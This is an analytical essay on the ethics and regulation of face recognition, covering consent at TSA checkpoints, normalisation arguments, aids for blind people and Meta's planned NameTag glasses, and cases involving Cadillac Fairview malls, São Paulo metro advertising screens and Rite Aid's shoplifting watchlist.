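Bureaucracy Times reports that in 2023 Merkley proposed banning the TSA from using face recognition, but the proposal died without a vote. The milder Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025 would require an alternative at every checkpoint and limit how long the TSA keeps data. It has supporters in both parties but was still in committee in September 2026. The Record quoted a summary from Merkley's office, which said that the TSA planned to expand face recognition to 430 airports and "eventually make it mandatory". This is an opponent's account of the agency's intentions, and the scan was still optional in November.

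### Whether a traveller's agreement counts

Consent normally counts only if people know they have a choice, can refuse without much trouble and understand roughly what they are agreeing to. Phone owners meet these conditions fairly easily, but passengers at a checkpoint often do not.

The philosopher Robison-Greene calls the circumstances at an airport "inherently coercive" and argues that the right to refuse a face scan may mean little there. Few passengers know they have it. Those who do may fear that an officer will detain them and make them miss a birth or a relative's death. Others don't want to embarrass themselves by holding up the queue.

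A defender could answer that little is at stake, since passengers have to show an officer their face and documents anyway, and the officer would learn their name without the scan. This is a fair point about obscurity, but someone who wrongly believes that a scan is compulsory has only complied with it, and the TSA cannot cite that compliance as evidence of consent.

The TSA could fix most of these faults. It could train officers to offer both kinds of check in the same tone of voice, put up clearer signs and give people who refuse an equally fast lane. If most passengers still chose the camera after these changes, their choice would be a good reason to consider the scans acceptable. The checkpoint evidence therefore shows that the TSA obtains consent badly, but not that it is impossible to obtain properly.

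The audit is more troubling because it concerns what passengers agree to. Even a passenger who read every sign would not have known that a contractor could copy passport images, since the TSA did not know while it was happening either. But those images were of documents, so a scanner with no camera could have the same weakness, and declining the photograph might not have protected anyone.

### The claim that nobody can consent

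Selinger and Hartzog argue that no one can validly consent to face surveillance, however good the signs and lanes are. They build on *Consentability*, in which Nancy Kim examines when consent can justify an activity. Her framework prioritizes the autonomy of individuals and of society, and accounts for how poorly people judge complicated risks.

They argue in part that the risks are too unclear for anyone to weigh. Someone who lets a company or agency add their face to a searchable database cannot know who will hold it in ten years, what other records those holders will link to it or how good the software will be by then. Surgery patients also consent without understanding everything that might go wrong, but a surgeon can tell them roughly how often an operation fails, while the operator of a face database has no comparable figure.

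The rest of the argument would hold even if people understood the risks perfectly. Obscurity is shared, so one person's consent can reduce everyone else's. Suppose 9,500 of a town's 10,000 residents agree to let street cameras identify them. A resident the cameras fail to recognise is then probably one of the 500 who refused, which leaves the operator far fewer people to consider. The cameras also have to scan every passer-by to find out who has agreed. Those who refuse therefore lose much of the obscurity they were trying to keep.

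This is a good argument against treating individual consent as sufficient for identification in public. Even an opt-in setting does not answer it. In 2019, after a $5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook announced that it would apply face recognition to new users only if they opted in. In *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition*, Hartzog acknowledged that this approach was intuitively appealing and that leaving the feature off by default was good design. But a default setting protects the person who controls it, while Selinger and Hartzog are concerned with everyone else.

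The argument does not easily extend to phone unlocking. The template stays on one device, so the owner has little need to predict how future databases might use it. Owners cannot be certain of this, because they cannot inspect the software and the manufacturer could in principle change it in an update. But such a manufacturer could also copy the owner's photographs, so face unlock requires little more trust than the owner has already placed in it. One person's choice also does not make anyone else easier to identify, even if 9,500 residents unlock their phones by face and only 500 do not.

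Selinger and Hartzog seem to recognise the difference, since they say valid consent to face surveillance is impossible but say only that there is good reason to be sceptical of consent as a justification for other uses, including verification. Airport checks fall in between. A passenger at the desk has no obscurity to lose, but refusing the scan becomes more conspicuous as more people accept it. If automatic gates replaced officers, refusing could also take longer.

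The collective argument is also a weaker case for bans than it may appear. Driving affects other people's air and safety, and a driver's consent does not settle whether that is acceptable, so societies make shared rules, some of which permit driving. A legislature could likewise allow some kinds of face recognition that no individual has the standing to approve on everyone's behalf. However, a majority may vote for surveillance that mostly burdens a minority. Hartzog and colleagues stress that an intrusion most people barely notice can be serious for people whom the authorities already watch closely. This is a reason to protect minorities from such votes, but it applies much more to street cameras than to phones.

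### From phones to streets

Hartzog and Selinger's other objection to phone unlocking, that it helps to normalise face recognition, does not depend on consent. Selinger and Leong (2021), in *The Ethics of Facial Recognition Technology*, treat the debate over such slippery slopes separately from the harms of perfect facial surveillance. The separation is useful because someone can be certain that total surveillance would be terrible and still doubt that unlocking phones leads to it.

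*Privacy Nicks* contains the fullest version of the argument. A "nick" is a use of technology that makes people's information somewhat more known or used but carries little immediate risk. A "chop" carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk, such as when someone stalks a person with PimEyes, a website that finds pictures of a person from a photograph of their face. *Privacy Nicks* argues that the law limits chops to some extent but does almost nothing about nicks, which add up. The route from phones to surveillance can be set out in five steps.

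1. People scan their faces every day because it is convenient, and repeated exposure makes them like the practice more.
2. They come to think of it as normal and stop asking whether it is acceptable.
3. Their approval spreads from verification to identification.
4. Operators add face recognition to cameras that are already in place, because each addition costs little.
5. Courts and legislators, who look to people's expectations when they judge privacy, allow the new practice, and it becomes the starting point for the next one.

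Hartzog and colleagues present this as a prediction of what is likely to happen, not a claim that allowing the first use logically commits anyone to the last. They accept that such predictions are often fallacious, and say that anyone making one must name the causes of each step and explain why nothing will weaken them in time. This standard is sensible, but their own argument only partly meets it.

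For the first step they cite the "mere exposure effect", the psychological finding that people tend to judge things more favourably after encountering them repeatedly. They also cite studies in which people who were familiar with a technology were more willing to use and accept it. This evidence is relevant, but acceptance may instead lead to familiarity, since people who were never worried about face recognition are more likely to try it. Judging by the League's volunteers, exposure has not won over everyone at airports either, though people with complaints may have been overrepresented among them.

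The second step rests partly on experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who found that people's idea of what is normal depends on both how common something is and how good they think it is. A practice can therefore seem more normal because it has spread. Hartzog and colleagues add that people like to think well of themselves, so they may find reasons to approve of a practice they already take part in. Their example is people who stay on Facebook despite disliking its surveillance.

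But these mechanisms come mostly from research on other subjects. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that "questions remain" about whether routine surveillance makes people view surveillance more favourably, how widespread the effect is and whether it carries over from one setting to another. They also accept that people who seem indifferent may have given up hope of changing anything. If people are resigned to surveillance but still dislike it, a legislature could act on their wishes.

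The third step is the most important for phone unlocking and has the least support. Hartzog and colleagues say only that accepting verification "might psychologically predispose" people to embrace identification. They offer a plausible parallel in summer camps that use face recognition to sort photographs for parents, who may then wonder why schools shouldn't use it too. But a camp is much more like a school than a phone is like a street camera. The authors would like researchers to follow the same people for years.

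The launch of Face ID might have provided a partial test. Apple put it on new phones while older models kept their fingerprint readers, so researchers could have asked owners of both about police cameras before and after the change. People who buy expensive new phones differ from other people, but comparing how each group's views changed would have accounted for some of the difference. If tolerance of street surveillance had grown more among the new phones' owners, the third step would look much stronger.

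The fourth step is easier to believe. It draws on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who described how an early decision can make a later one cheaper. A town might buy ordinary security cameras to deter crime, with the support of residents who oppose face recognition. Years later, adding the software costs very little because the town has already paid for the cameras, so opponents have to argue against a bargain. This can happen without anyone's attitudes changing. But it depends on the town having cameras it can upgrade, and a phone that checks its owner's face doesn't provide them.

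The fifth step has good support in American law, though the evidence is mixed. Courts often ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and people expect less privacy as surveillance spreads. In *California v. Greenwood*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect rubbish bags left by the street from police searches, because anyone could look inside. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the same court extended protection to records of where a mobile phone had been, when nearly everybody carried one. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that courts regularly restore the balance in this way when technology gives the police new powers. Hartzog and colleagues reply that this cannot work under current rules, since even strong privacy laws let exposure grow.

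### Getting used to something, or learning that it is harmless

Security cameras once struck many people as very invasive and now attract little notice. Hartzog and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, and suggest that Americans would have rejected the cameras if they had come with face recognition from the start. They may be right, but people also lose their fear of things that turn out to be less harmful than they expected. Someone who has lived near a camera for ten years without suffering for it has some evidence about how harmful it is. If critics attribute every such change of mind to normalisation, they cannot recognise when a fear was mistaken.

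*Privacy Nicks* discusses Amazon's Just Walk Out system, which uses cameras and sensors to let people leave a shop without stopping at a till. Customers could enter with a palm scan or a QR code, or skip the system and pay at a kiosk. Amazon also said that it did not plan to use the video for advertising. *Privacy Nicks* concludes that the company still failed to respect privacy, because it had started an entire population down a slippery slope. If no safeguard would change that conclusion, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

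A better test is whether people would accept the final practice if they judged it on its merits, knowing what it does and who is worse off because of it. People who had learned that street cameras were harmless could pass this test while the cameras only recorded. If a council proposed using the cameras to identify passers-by, residents would have to judge that use separately, and being used to cameras should not count as a reason to accept it.

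The argument's proponents have a strong reply to the demand for more evidence. Hartzog and colleagues warn that the right studies would take years, and that a legislature that waits for them may find the public no longer objects. Caution makes sense when a change is hard to reverse, and many phone owners would lose little from a ban on face unlock, because a passcode or a fingerprint does the same job. Suppose a country that bans street identification but allows face unlock has a 30% chance of ending up with mass surveillance, and that banning face unlock as well would cut this to 29%. If mass surveillance is bad enough, that reduction could outweigh the few seconds that face unlock saves each owner.

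But nobody has shown that the difference exists, let alone that it is as large as one point. The best-supported steps would still happen without phone unlocking. Towns would still have cheap cameras to upgrade, governments would still have licence photographs, and courts would still consider expectations that people formed in other ways.

Hartzog writes elsewhere that US law makes mass surveillance "nearly inevitable", whereas *Privacy Nicks* says that people can prevent it by weakening whatever drives it. If prevention is possible, the last two steps are the obvious place to start. A legislature could forbid police and councils to connect face recognition to street cameras, with a rule that does not depend on what people have come to expect. Even if phone owners grew as comfortable with face scans as Hartzog and Selinger fear, the rule would still bind the police until a later legislature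 repealed it.

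## Recognising faces for blind people, and Meta's smart glasses

Blind people have a stronger claim to face recognition than people who use it to unlock a phone and could type a passcode instead. It could tell blind people who is in a room, which sighted people can see at a glance but blind people often struggle to find out any other way. But a device that does this has to point a camera at other people, most of whom have not consented.

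### What people miss without a glance

In *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2018), researchers from Cornell Tech and Facebook interviewed eight legally blind people about their social lives. The participants most wanted to know who was nearby, and then where each person was. Five also wanted to know what people looked like, and three wanted to know their facial expressions. Others said they could work out expressions from a conversation.

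All eight could identify friends by voice, but had to wait for them to speak. Some called out to ask who was there, which is awkward in a library and doesn't work well in a busy restaurant. One woman had arranged to meet her husband, who is also blind, inside the entrance of a shopping mall. They stood about ten feet apart until a stranger told her he was there.

People with face blindness, or prosopagnosia, can see a face but struggle to recognise whose it is. An anonymous reader commenting on Road to VR's *Meta’s Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses* described losing a consulting job after failing to recognise clients and colleagues outside the office. One anonymous comment is weak evidence of how common such losses are, but it describes a problem that spoken introductions would not easily solve, because clients don't expect to reintroduce themselves to someone they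 think they know.

The people Zhao and colleagues interviewed considered it their right to know who was around, since sighted people always do. This is a good argument, because nobody needs permission to recognise a friend across a room. A law that stops a blind person from doing so with a camera therefore needs a justification.

Equal access is a good argument for a device that recognises people its user knows, but gives little support to one that names everybody. Sighted people recognise those they have met or seen in pictures, but they can't learn a stranger's name at a glance. Some cases are borderline, such as that of a participant who wanted to spot the head of an organisation at an event and introduce herself, as a sighted guest could do after looking up a photograph.

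### A week with a prototype

Zhao and colleagues then built Accessibility Bot, which ran in Facebook's Messenger app. The user pointed a phone at people and heard how many faces were in view. A double tap sent the picture to a server, which compared the faces with those of the user's 200 closest Facebook friends and returned any names it found, from left to right. The bot could name only friends who had "tag suggestions" turned on, a setting that let Facebook suggest their names in photographs. It called everyone else an "unknown person" and then discarded the picture.

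Six legally blind people used the Bot for a week, and four found it helpful. One said she had far more Facebook friends than voices she could recognise. The two who were totally blind had the most trouble, largely because they could not aim the camera well enough to take a sharp picture of a whole face.

The software was more than 97% accurate on a standard set of photographs. Participants estimated its accuracy in daily use at 63% on average, with answers ranging from 20% to 90%. The researchers did not keep the pictures, so they could not check these estimates. Participants often asked a sighted person to check the names, which removes much of the software's benefit.

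This is a small study of old software, and each participant received $100 a day. Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2018, and a camera in glasses at least points where the wearer's head does. The participants' worries about using a camera around other people are less likely to be out of date. Matt and Anne were the two totally blind participants. Matt feared that scanning a room would make people uncomfortable and make blind users "look like a creep". Anne used the Bot mostly among blind friends, because she had to explain it to sighted ones.

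Most of the others thought it acceptable in public but would have preferred a less noticeable device, such as smart glasses. Their wish not to stand out is understandable, but it conflicts with the interests of people nearby, who would be less likely to notice the camera and object to it. An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues cite found that people accept a wearable camera more readily if it helps someone with a disability. They may become less accepting if millions of sighted people wear the same glasses, because bystanders will be unable to tell who needs them.

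Blind people may also be bystanders whom others watch or record. *Understanding the Physical Safety, Security, and Privacy Concerns of People* (2017) noted that existing devices did not help blind people detect thieves or eavesdroppers nearby. Ariana Aboulafia leads work on disability and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. In *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (2026), she points out that the glasses signal recording with a small light, which many blind passers-by cannot see. She adds that disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and violence from partners, which glasses that identify people could make easier.

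### What blind users lost in 2021

In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would close the system that recognised people in Facebook photographs and delete more than a billion people's face templates. In the announcement, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Jerome Pesenti (2021), Meta's vice-president for AI, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. The company had also faced years of litigation. It paid $650 million to settle a class action by Illinois users, and in 2024 agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar allegations.

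The closure affected automatic alt text, which describes photographs for blind users. According to Pesenti, it had been identifying people in about 4% of photographs. An update to Meta's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) said that descriptions would still mention that a person was present but would no longer name them.

Blind users therefore lost a useful but fairly minor feature. Only about one photograph in 25 had come with a name, and whoever posts a picture can still write the names underneath. They did not lose a way to recognise people in front of them, because Accessibility Bot was only a research prototype.

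Meta might have avoided even this loss by asking people whether it could keep their templates solely to name them to blind friends, and deleting the rest. Nobody knows how many would have agreed, but Meta did not need to keep a billion templates for suggesting tags to everyone in order to help blind users.

Commentators did not always consider blind users either. In ASU News' *The ethical implications of facial recognition technology*, the ethicist Gaymon Bennett welcomed the closure as proof that a company could shut such a system down. Bennett saw "real questions" about face recognition for blind people, but admitted not having asked disabled people whether it was a good idea. Three years earlier, Zhao and colleagues had complained that the debate about privacy and real-time face recognition neglected access for blind people.

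### NameTag

Meta's smart glasses have a camera in the frame and work with an app on the wearer's phone. Aboulafia reports that sales reached 7 million in 2025, up from 2 million in the previous two years combined. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported on internal documents about a plan to let the glasses identify people. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, one document proposed releasing the feature, called Name Tag, at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public. Meta also expected a "dynamic political environment" to keep its critics busy with other matters.

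EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asked federal and state regulators to keep the feature off the market. The Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network and other organisations signed a letter of protest with the Consumer Federation of America (2026). In April a coalition of 75 organisations, including the ACLU (2026), told Meta to abandon the plan. According to Engadget's *Meta warned by dozens of organizations*, the coalition said that neither a redesign nor a right to opt out could solve the problem.

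On 4 June the technology magazine WIRED reported in *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* that much of the system was already on people's phones, as dormant code in the Meta AI app. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and Meta had begun adding the main components by January. One AI model would find a face in the camera's picture, another would crop it, and a third would turn it into a template. The phone would compare this with its stored templates and alert the wearer to a match. It would save unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending".

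Two outside security researchers examined the app and reproduced key parts of the analysis. The feature was not available to users. *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a researcher found that no part of the feature was running or sending biometric data to Meta. WIRED could not establish whose faces the phone would be able to recognise.

Meta told WIRED that it had made no final decision and that the code was "merely evidence" that it was exploring such features. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta also said it was "not building a central face database". This could be true, since each phone might hold only a small collection of templates. But WIRED found that the app was set up to receive updates to the collection from Meta, so the company could presumably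 have enlarged it later.

After the report, Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, said that the company could not explain how the feature would work because it "does not exist". Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". The next day Meta released a version of the app without the face recognition software, though WIRED found a few fragments of it, including a dormant link to a recognised person's profile. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), Meta denied that the timing was related to the report.

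Meta would not tell WIRED whether it was building the tool for blind people. A company whose main purpose was accessibility would have had an obvious reason to say yes. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) reported on a Meta patent for a system that would recognise people and turn video of an evening into a highlight reel. Companies patent many things they never sell, but this system has little to do with blindness. In September Meta announced its first glasses without a camera, according to *Meta Connect 2026* (2026).

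Aboulafia accuses Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse", and quotes the American Foundation for the Blind as calling the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". The second criticism is weaker than it sounds, because blind people benefit from many products that companies designed for everyone. In Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026), the blind veteran Donald Overton describes using the glasses to read menus and find his way through airports, without the backpack of assistive devices he used to carry. But neither task requires identifying anyone, so Meta can drop NameTag without losing these benefits.

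Meta's motives still help us predict what it would build. A company that mainly wants to help blind people can stop at recognising their friends, but one selling glasses to the public has reasons to go further.

### Friends, users and strangers

Aboulafia describes two versions that Meta was reportedly considering. One would recognise people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, and the other anyone with a public account. A device could also search for anyone with a photograph online. The ACLU coalition's letter mentions Harvard students who did this to identify strangers on the Boston subway. The table compares this kind of search with the platform version and with a stricter version that recognises only contacts who have agreed.

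| Whom the device can name | Who gains | Whose face it processes without agreement | Whether something else would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts who have agreed | Blind and face-blind people, among those they know | Bystanders, while the device checks that they are not contacts | Often a greeting, but not in very noisy or quiet places |
| Any user of a platform | The same people at events full of strangers, and anyone curious about a stranger | Bystanders, and users who only agreed to share pictures | Usually an introduction |
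| Anyone with a photograph online | Mostly people who want to identify strangers, including stalkers | Nearly everyone in view | An introduction |

Even a device that names only the wearer's contacts has to process strangers' faces to check that they aren't contacts. This would be wrong if it were always wrong to process a face without agreement, but it is hard to say what strangers lose if the device labels them unknown and deletes their templates a second later. The wearer learns no more than a sighted person would, and nobody can use the scan to trace the strangers afterwards.

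Storing a face is different from comparing it momentarily. NameTag's "pending" folder would have held pictures and templates of people the wearer had merely passed, ready for later processing, and a later update could have named them. A sensible rule would let a device make the momentary comparison without the person's consent, but require consent before storing their face.

OrCam already sells a camera for blind people that is close to the narrow design. The wearer adds the faces of friends, family and colleagues, so the device doesn't need a social network. The friends may not have agreed to this, but a sighted abuser would gain little from it, since he can already recognise the people he knows. The device can also announce whether a stranger is a man, woman or child. This is face analysis, and it could misdescribe some people even if the device never confused two faces.

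Recognising any user of a platform is much harder to defend. People with public Instagram accounts let strangers see their pictures, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to let a stranger in a bar find the account from their face. Asking them first would remove most of this objection. For example, guests at a conference could agree to let other guests' glasses identify them for the day, which would help the participant who wanted to introduce herself to the head of an organisation. A conference for blind people would be a good place to try this, if the organisers deleted the templates afterwards.

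An opt-out works badly if the device can search the whole internet. People who have never had an account may not know that anyone can find them, and to exclude them reliably, the operator would need templates of their faces to recognise and ignore them. The coalition is therefore right that an opt-out would not make this design acceptable, but its objection is weaker against a device that recognises only a few people who have agreed to it.

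Naming strangers would also make the device less reliable for blind people. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a stranger has about a 0.2% chance of matching one of the wearer's 200 contacts. With a billion faces in the database, the device would find an average of 10,000 false matches for each stranger. Even at one false match in 500 million comparisons, which the best software has achieved with mugshots, it would find an average of two. A sighted wearer could compare the suggested profile picture with the person, but a blind wearer might trust someone because the device gave the wrong name.

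A stranger's name would also do little to address the safety worries that blind people describe, because it would not reveal that someone was reaching for a wallet or listening to a conversation. A device that warned its user when somebody was standing very close could help more, without identifying the person.

### What one good use shows about a ban

Critics who say that face recognition has few socially positive uses can accept this use without contradicting themselves, and Stark allows for it as a possible exception. It is evidence against the claim that other methods nearly always work as well, because voices and phone calls don't work in many of the places where people meet. But there is little evidence about how much blind people benefit, and the trial of Accessibility Bot was small.

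A ban on all uses of face recognition would forbid OrCam's device as well as NameTag. It would take a useful aid from people who have few alternatives, to spare strangers a brief scan that does them very little harm. That is hard to justify unless allowing the aid would lead to something much worse.

The glasses make this danger more concrete than phone unlocking did. Millions of smart glasses could give someone a network of cameras facing strangers, which face unlock does not. Once the glasses could recognise friends, a company might need little more than a larger database to make them recognise strangers. It could make that change before the public had grown used to face recognition, so the danger does not depend on normalisation.

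A legislature could block that step while allowing devices like OrCam's. It could limit these devices to recognising people who have agreed to let the wearer add their faces, require them to delete every other face immediately, and forbid manufacturers to add faces remotely. WIRED's investigation suggests that outsiders can check some of this, though the investigation came months after the first components reached people's phones. Outsiders would find it even harder to check what happens on a company's servers, so the exception would be safest if it covered only devices that match faces without using a server.

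## Advertising screens and store watchlists

A blind person who scans a room with a camera learns what sighted people can already see. Companies that put cameras in advertising screens have no comparable need, and the people they scan get little in return. A shop that scans its customers to keep out people who have attacked its staff has a much better reason than an advertiser does, even though the two may use nearly the same cameras and software.

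### How a screen measures its audience

A camera in the frame of a digital screen can help estimate how many people look at an advert, while the owner of a paper poster can only estimate how many walk past it. Software detects each face turned towards the screen, times how long it stays turned that way and estimates the person's age and sex. Some systems also classify facial expressions to show advertisers whether people seemed to like the advert.

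These figures help the owner set prices. Suppose 1,000 people look at a screen between five and six o'clock, and the software classes 400 of them as women aged 25 to 32. A company that sells to young women might pay extra for that hour. A faster system can also choose an advert to suit whoever is standing there, such as one for toys if it detects a child.

All of this is face analysis, which doesn't require the owner to know who anybody is. To recognise a returning customer, the system would have to keep a template from the first visit and compare it with later faces. It still wouldn't need a name, because a template and a list of visits are enough to single someone out.

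In practice, counting a screen's viewers can be hard to separate from recognising them. Someone who glances away and back should count as one viewer, so the software has to decide whether two pictures show the same face. It can track the face's position from one video frame to the next, which requires no template. Or it can compute and compare templates, which is face recognition, even if only for a few seconds. Passers-by cannot tell which method a screen uses.

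### Five million templates in Canadian malls

In July 2018 someone posted a photograph on Reddit of a directory screen in a Calgary shopping mall. The screen showed lines of code that included "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated the mall's owner, Cadillac Fairview, one of the largest mall owners in North America.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) describes cameras behind the protective glass of mall directories, where visitors would not easily notice them. The company ran face-analysis software on them in 12 malls from 31 May to 31 July 2018, after testing it in 2017. When the software detected a face, it held the picture in memory for a few milliseconds, computed a template and estimated the person's age and sex. In one sample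 it gave a 90% probability that the person was male, 54% that he was between 38 and 43, and 33% that he was between 48 and 53. The eight age groups had gaps between them, so a 35-year-old fit into none. These estimates may be good enough for a rough profile of a crowd.

Cadillac Fairview said the system was anonymous and collected no personal information. The company had not compared anyone with a database of known people, and it said it kept only the estimates of age and sex. It also hired a professor, who concluded that nobody could trace those estimates back to a customer. But the professor had seen only part of the code and some documents from the case. In the report, the professor mentioned FaceNet, a face recognition program.

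The investigators then obtained the database of Mappedin, the contractor that ran the directories. It held 5,061,324 face templates, each stored with an estimated age and sex, a location and a time. Nobody knows how many people they came from, because one visitor could produce many templates. Mappedin could not explain why it had kept the templates, and said that the person responsible for the code had left.

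The commissioners found no evidence that either company had tried to identify anyone. They still judged the templates sensitive personal information, because whoever held them could compare them with photographs online. A thief who copied the database could have learned which mall a person had visited and when. Mappedin had taken the server out of service, but the investigators noted that someone could easily switch it back on.

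Cadillac Fairview argued that visitors had consented through its privacy policy, if consent was necessary at all. The policy was 5,000 words long. About 2,300 words in, it mentioned cameras that monitored foot traffic and might help predict "demographic information". Stickers on the mall doors told visitors where to find the policy, but said the company recorded video for "safety and security". When an investigator asked for the policy at a service desk, the employee seemed confused.

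The commissioners decided the company should have asked people to opt in before it captured their faces. They suggested a message on the directory's screen, and said that people who refused should still be able to use the map. Cadillac Fairview disagreed with the findings. It had already switched the software off, and it deleted the templates except any it had to keep for legal reasons. But it would not promise to ask for opt-in consent if it used the software again.

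The same investigation shows that Cadillac Fairview could have done much of this without cameras. It also counted visitors through the Wi-Fi signals from their phones. It replaced each phone's identifier with a scrambled code and recorded only which zone of the mall the phone was in, partly to show advertisers and shops what its properties were worth. The commissioners found no serious possibility that anyone could link this information to a person, so the company did not need consent. The cameras added estimates of age and sex, which the company could also have obtained by surveying volunteers.

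### Reading passengers' reactions in São Paulo

ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed "interactive doors" at seven stations in 2018. Access Now's *Brazil Expert Opinion Facial Categorization* describes them as advertising panels with a camera above. When a case over the doors was decided, the digital rights group said the system inferred emotion, sex and age, which allowed ViaQuatro to tailor future adverts. Access Now estimated that the ruling would protect around 350,000 passers-by.

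A consumer institute sued ViaQuatro in August 2018. A judge ordered the company to switch the cameras off within 48 hours or be fined 50,000 reais a day, and later told it to cover them with stickers. ViaQuatro's defence resembled Cadillac Fairview's. It said the doors detected faces and sorted them into categories without recognising anyone, and that it stored no images and used the results only for statistics. It also said the metro authority had allowed it to earn money from advertising.

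In a judgment published by the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled against ViaQuatro. Nobody had told passengers about the cameras, before or afterwards. Some passengers were children, whom Brazilian law specially protects, and the company had barely responded to arguments about them. The judge also gave weight to its commercial purpose. She wrote that collecting images to keep passengers safe would be acceptable and even necessary, but ViaQuatro had collected them for advertising.

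The judge agreed with the public prosecutors that the worst abuse was making the survey compulsory. Passengers have to stand on the platform to catch a train, so they could not avoid the survey as a shopper can avoid a directory screen by walking round it. The prosecutors also said that the data did nothing to improve the service and that the profits went to ViaQuatro instead of keeping fares down.

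The institute, Idec, had asked for at least 100 million reais in damages, and the judge awarded 100,000. An appeal court raised this to 500,000 in May 2023, but ViaQuatro could still appeal (Idec, 2023). Even the larger sum may not deter a big company, although ViaQuatro had also lost the use of its cameras.

The ruling covers more than templates. It requires users' consent for any software that recognises *or detects* faces, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). That may be too strict for a screen that only counts faces and discards everything else, but it is easier to justify for ViaQuatro's doors, which recorded how people reacted to adverts they had not chosen to see.

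### Whether audience measurement harms anyone

Advertisers learn more about who looks at the screens, and the screens' owners can charge them more. Shoppers may see adverts that suit them slightly better, but they would lose very little if companies went back to counting people without looking at their faces.

But a use with small benefits can still be harmless, and neither case showed that a company had manipulated anyone. According to the São Paulo complaint, quoted in Instituto Alana's *Amicus Curiae Alana* (2019), ViaQuatro could sell data on people's reactions to others, who would use it to direct their advertising. That plan was plausible, but it is not evidence that passengers bought anything they would not have bought otherwise. The judge refused to compensate individual passengers, partly because the institute had provided no evidence of the size of their losses or of ViaQuatro's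 profit. She did award damages for harm to passengers as a group, which the law did not require anyone to measure.

Showing a toy advertisement when software estimates that the viewer is a child is roughly like buying advertising time during children's television. Software that responds to a viewer's mood would be more worrying, because sellers could learn to approach people when they are miserable. It would also have to infer a stranger's feelings from their expression, which is unreliable from a single glance.

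Advertisers could also use screens to discriminate. An employer could pay for a screen to show a well-paid job only to men, and women would have no way of knowing what they had missed. Screens that guess gender could make the kinds of errors that Gender Shades found in such software, and Raji and colleagues' objection to it also applies. A wrong guess about one person makes almost no difference if the screen only adds up totals, but if it changes its advert in response, the person and their friends may see the mistake.

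The objection about lost obscurity hardly applies to true face analysis, because an hourly total of viewers does not help anyone find out where a particular person has been. But Cadillac Fairview's directories collected everything an operator would need to recognise returning visitors, while the company maintained that they were anonymous. The company could have started recognising them without installing new cameras. A law that banned only *identifying* people would not have stopped it from building the database.

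Lawmakers could apply the rules for face recognition to any system that computes templates, whatever its owner does with them. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal took a similar approach on 4 February 2026 in a case about the hardware chain Bunnings. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* explains that the tribunal held the company had collected sensitive information even though it deleted most templates after about four milliseconds. An Australian advertising screen that computed templates would probably be collecting sensitive information too, and its owner would find it hard to argue that asking for consent was impracticable. Few shoppers would stop to agree, so an opt-in rule might end this form of advertising, but that would be a small loss because such advertising offers the public little.

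### Rite Aid and the wrong customers

Bunnings and the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had a more serious purpose. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used live face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company in a federal lawsuit of failing to protect customers from false matches.

The FTC's account comes from its complaint, which the parties settled without a trial. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations but was glad to have reached an agreement, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*.

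Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were poor quality. Some were screenshots from security video, others came from employees' phones, and the FTC says a few came from news stories. When the system reported a match, it alerted employees on their phones. For most people on the list, employees had instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

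In one five-day period, a single picture in Rite Aid's system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops between New York and Seattle. In May 2020 employees in the Bronx added a picture that produced more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Four of the alerts placed the same person in New York and California within 24 hours. This picture accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, so the system must have sent more than 20,000 in total. Nobody knows how many were wrong, because Rite Aid did not keep track. It had not asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, and the supplier's contract expressly excluded any guarantee of accuracy.

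False matches led employees to follow customers around shops, search them, accuse them of theft in front of their families and send them away without their medicines. CBS News reported that one employee searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and that her mother missed work because the girl was so distressed. The FTC found that false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were.

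Much of this was bad management. Rite Aid could have rejected blurred photographs, tested the software and caught matches that placed the same person in Los Angeles and the Bronx at once. But the size of the list would have caused trouble even in a well-run shop. The table applies the formula for searching a database to 10,000 visits by people who are not on the list, at two possible false-match rates.

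| People on the watchlist | False alerts at one false match in 100,000 comparisons | False alerts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 30 | about 3 |
| 3,000 | about 296 | about 30 |
| 30,000 | about 2,592 | about 296 |

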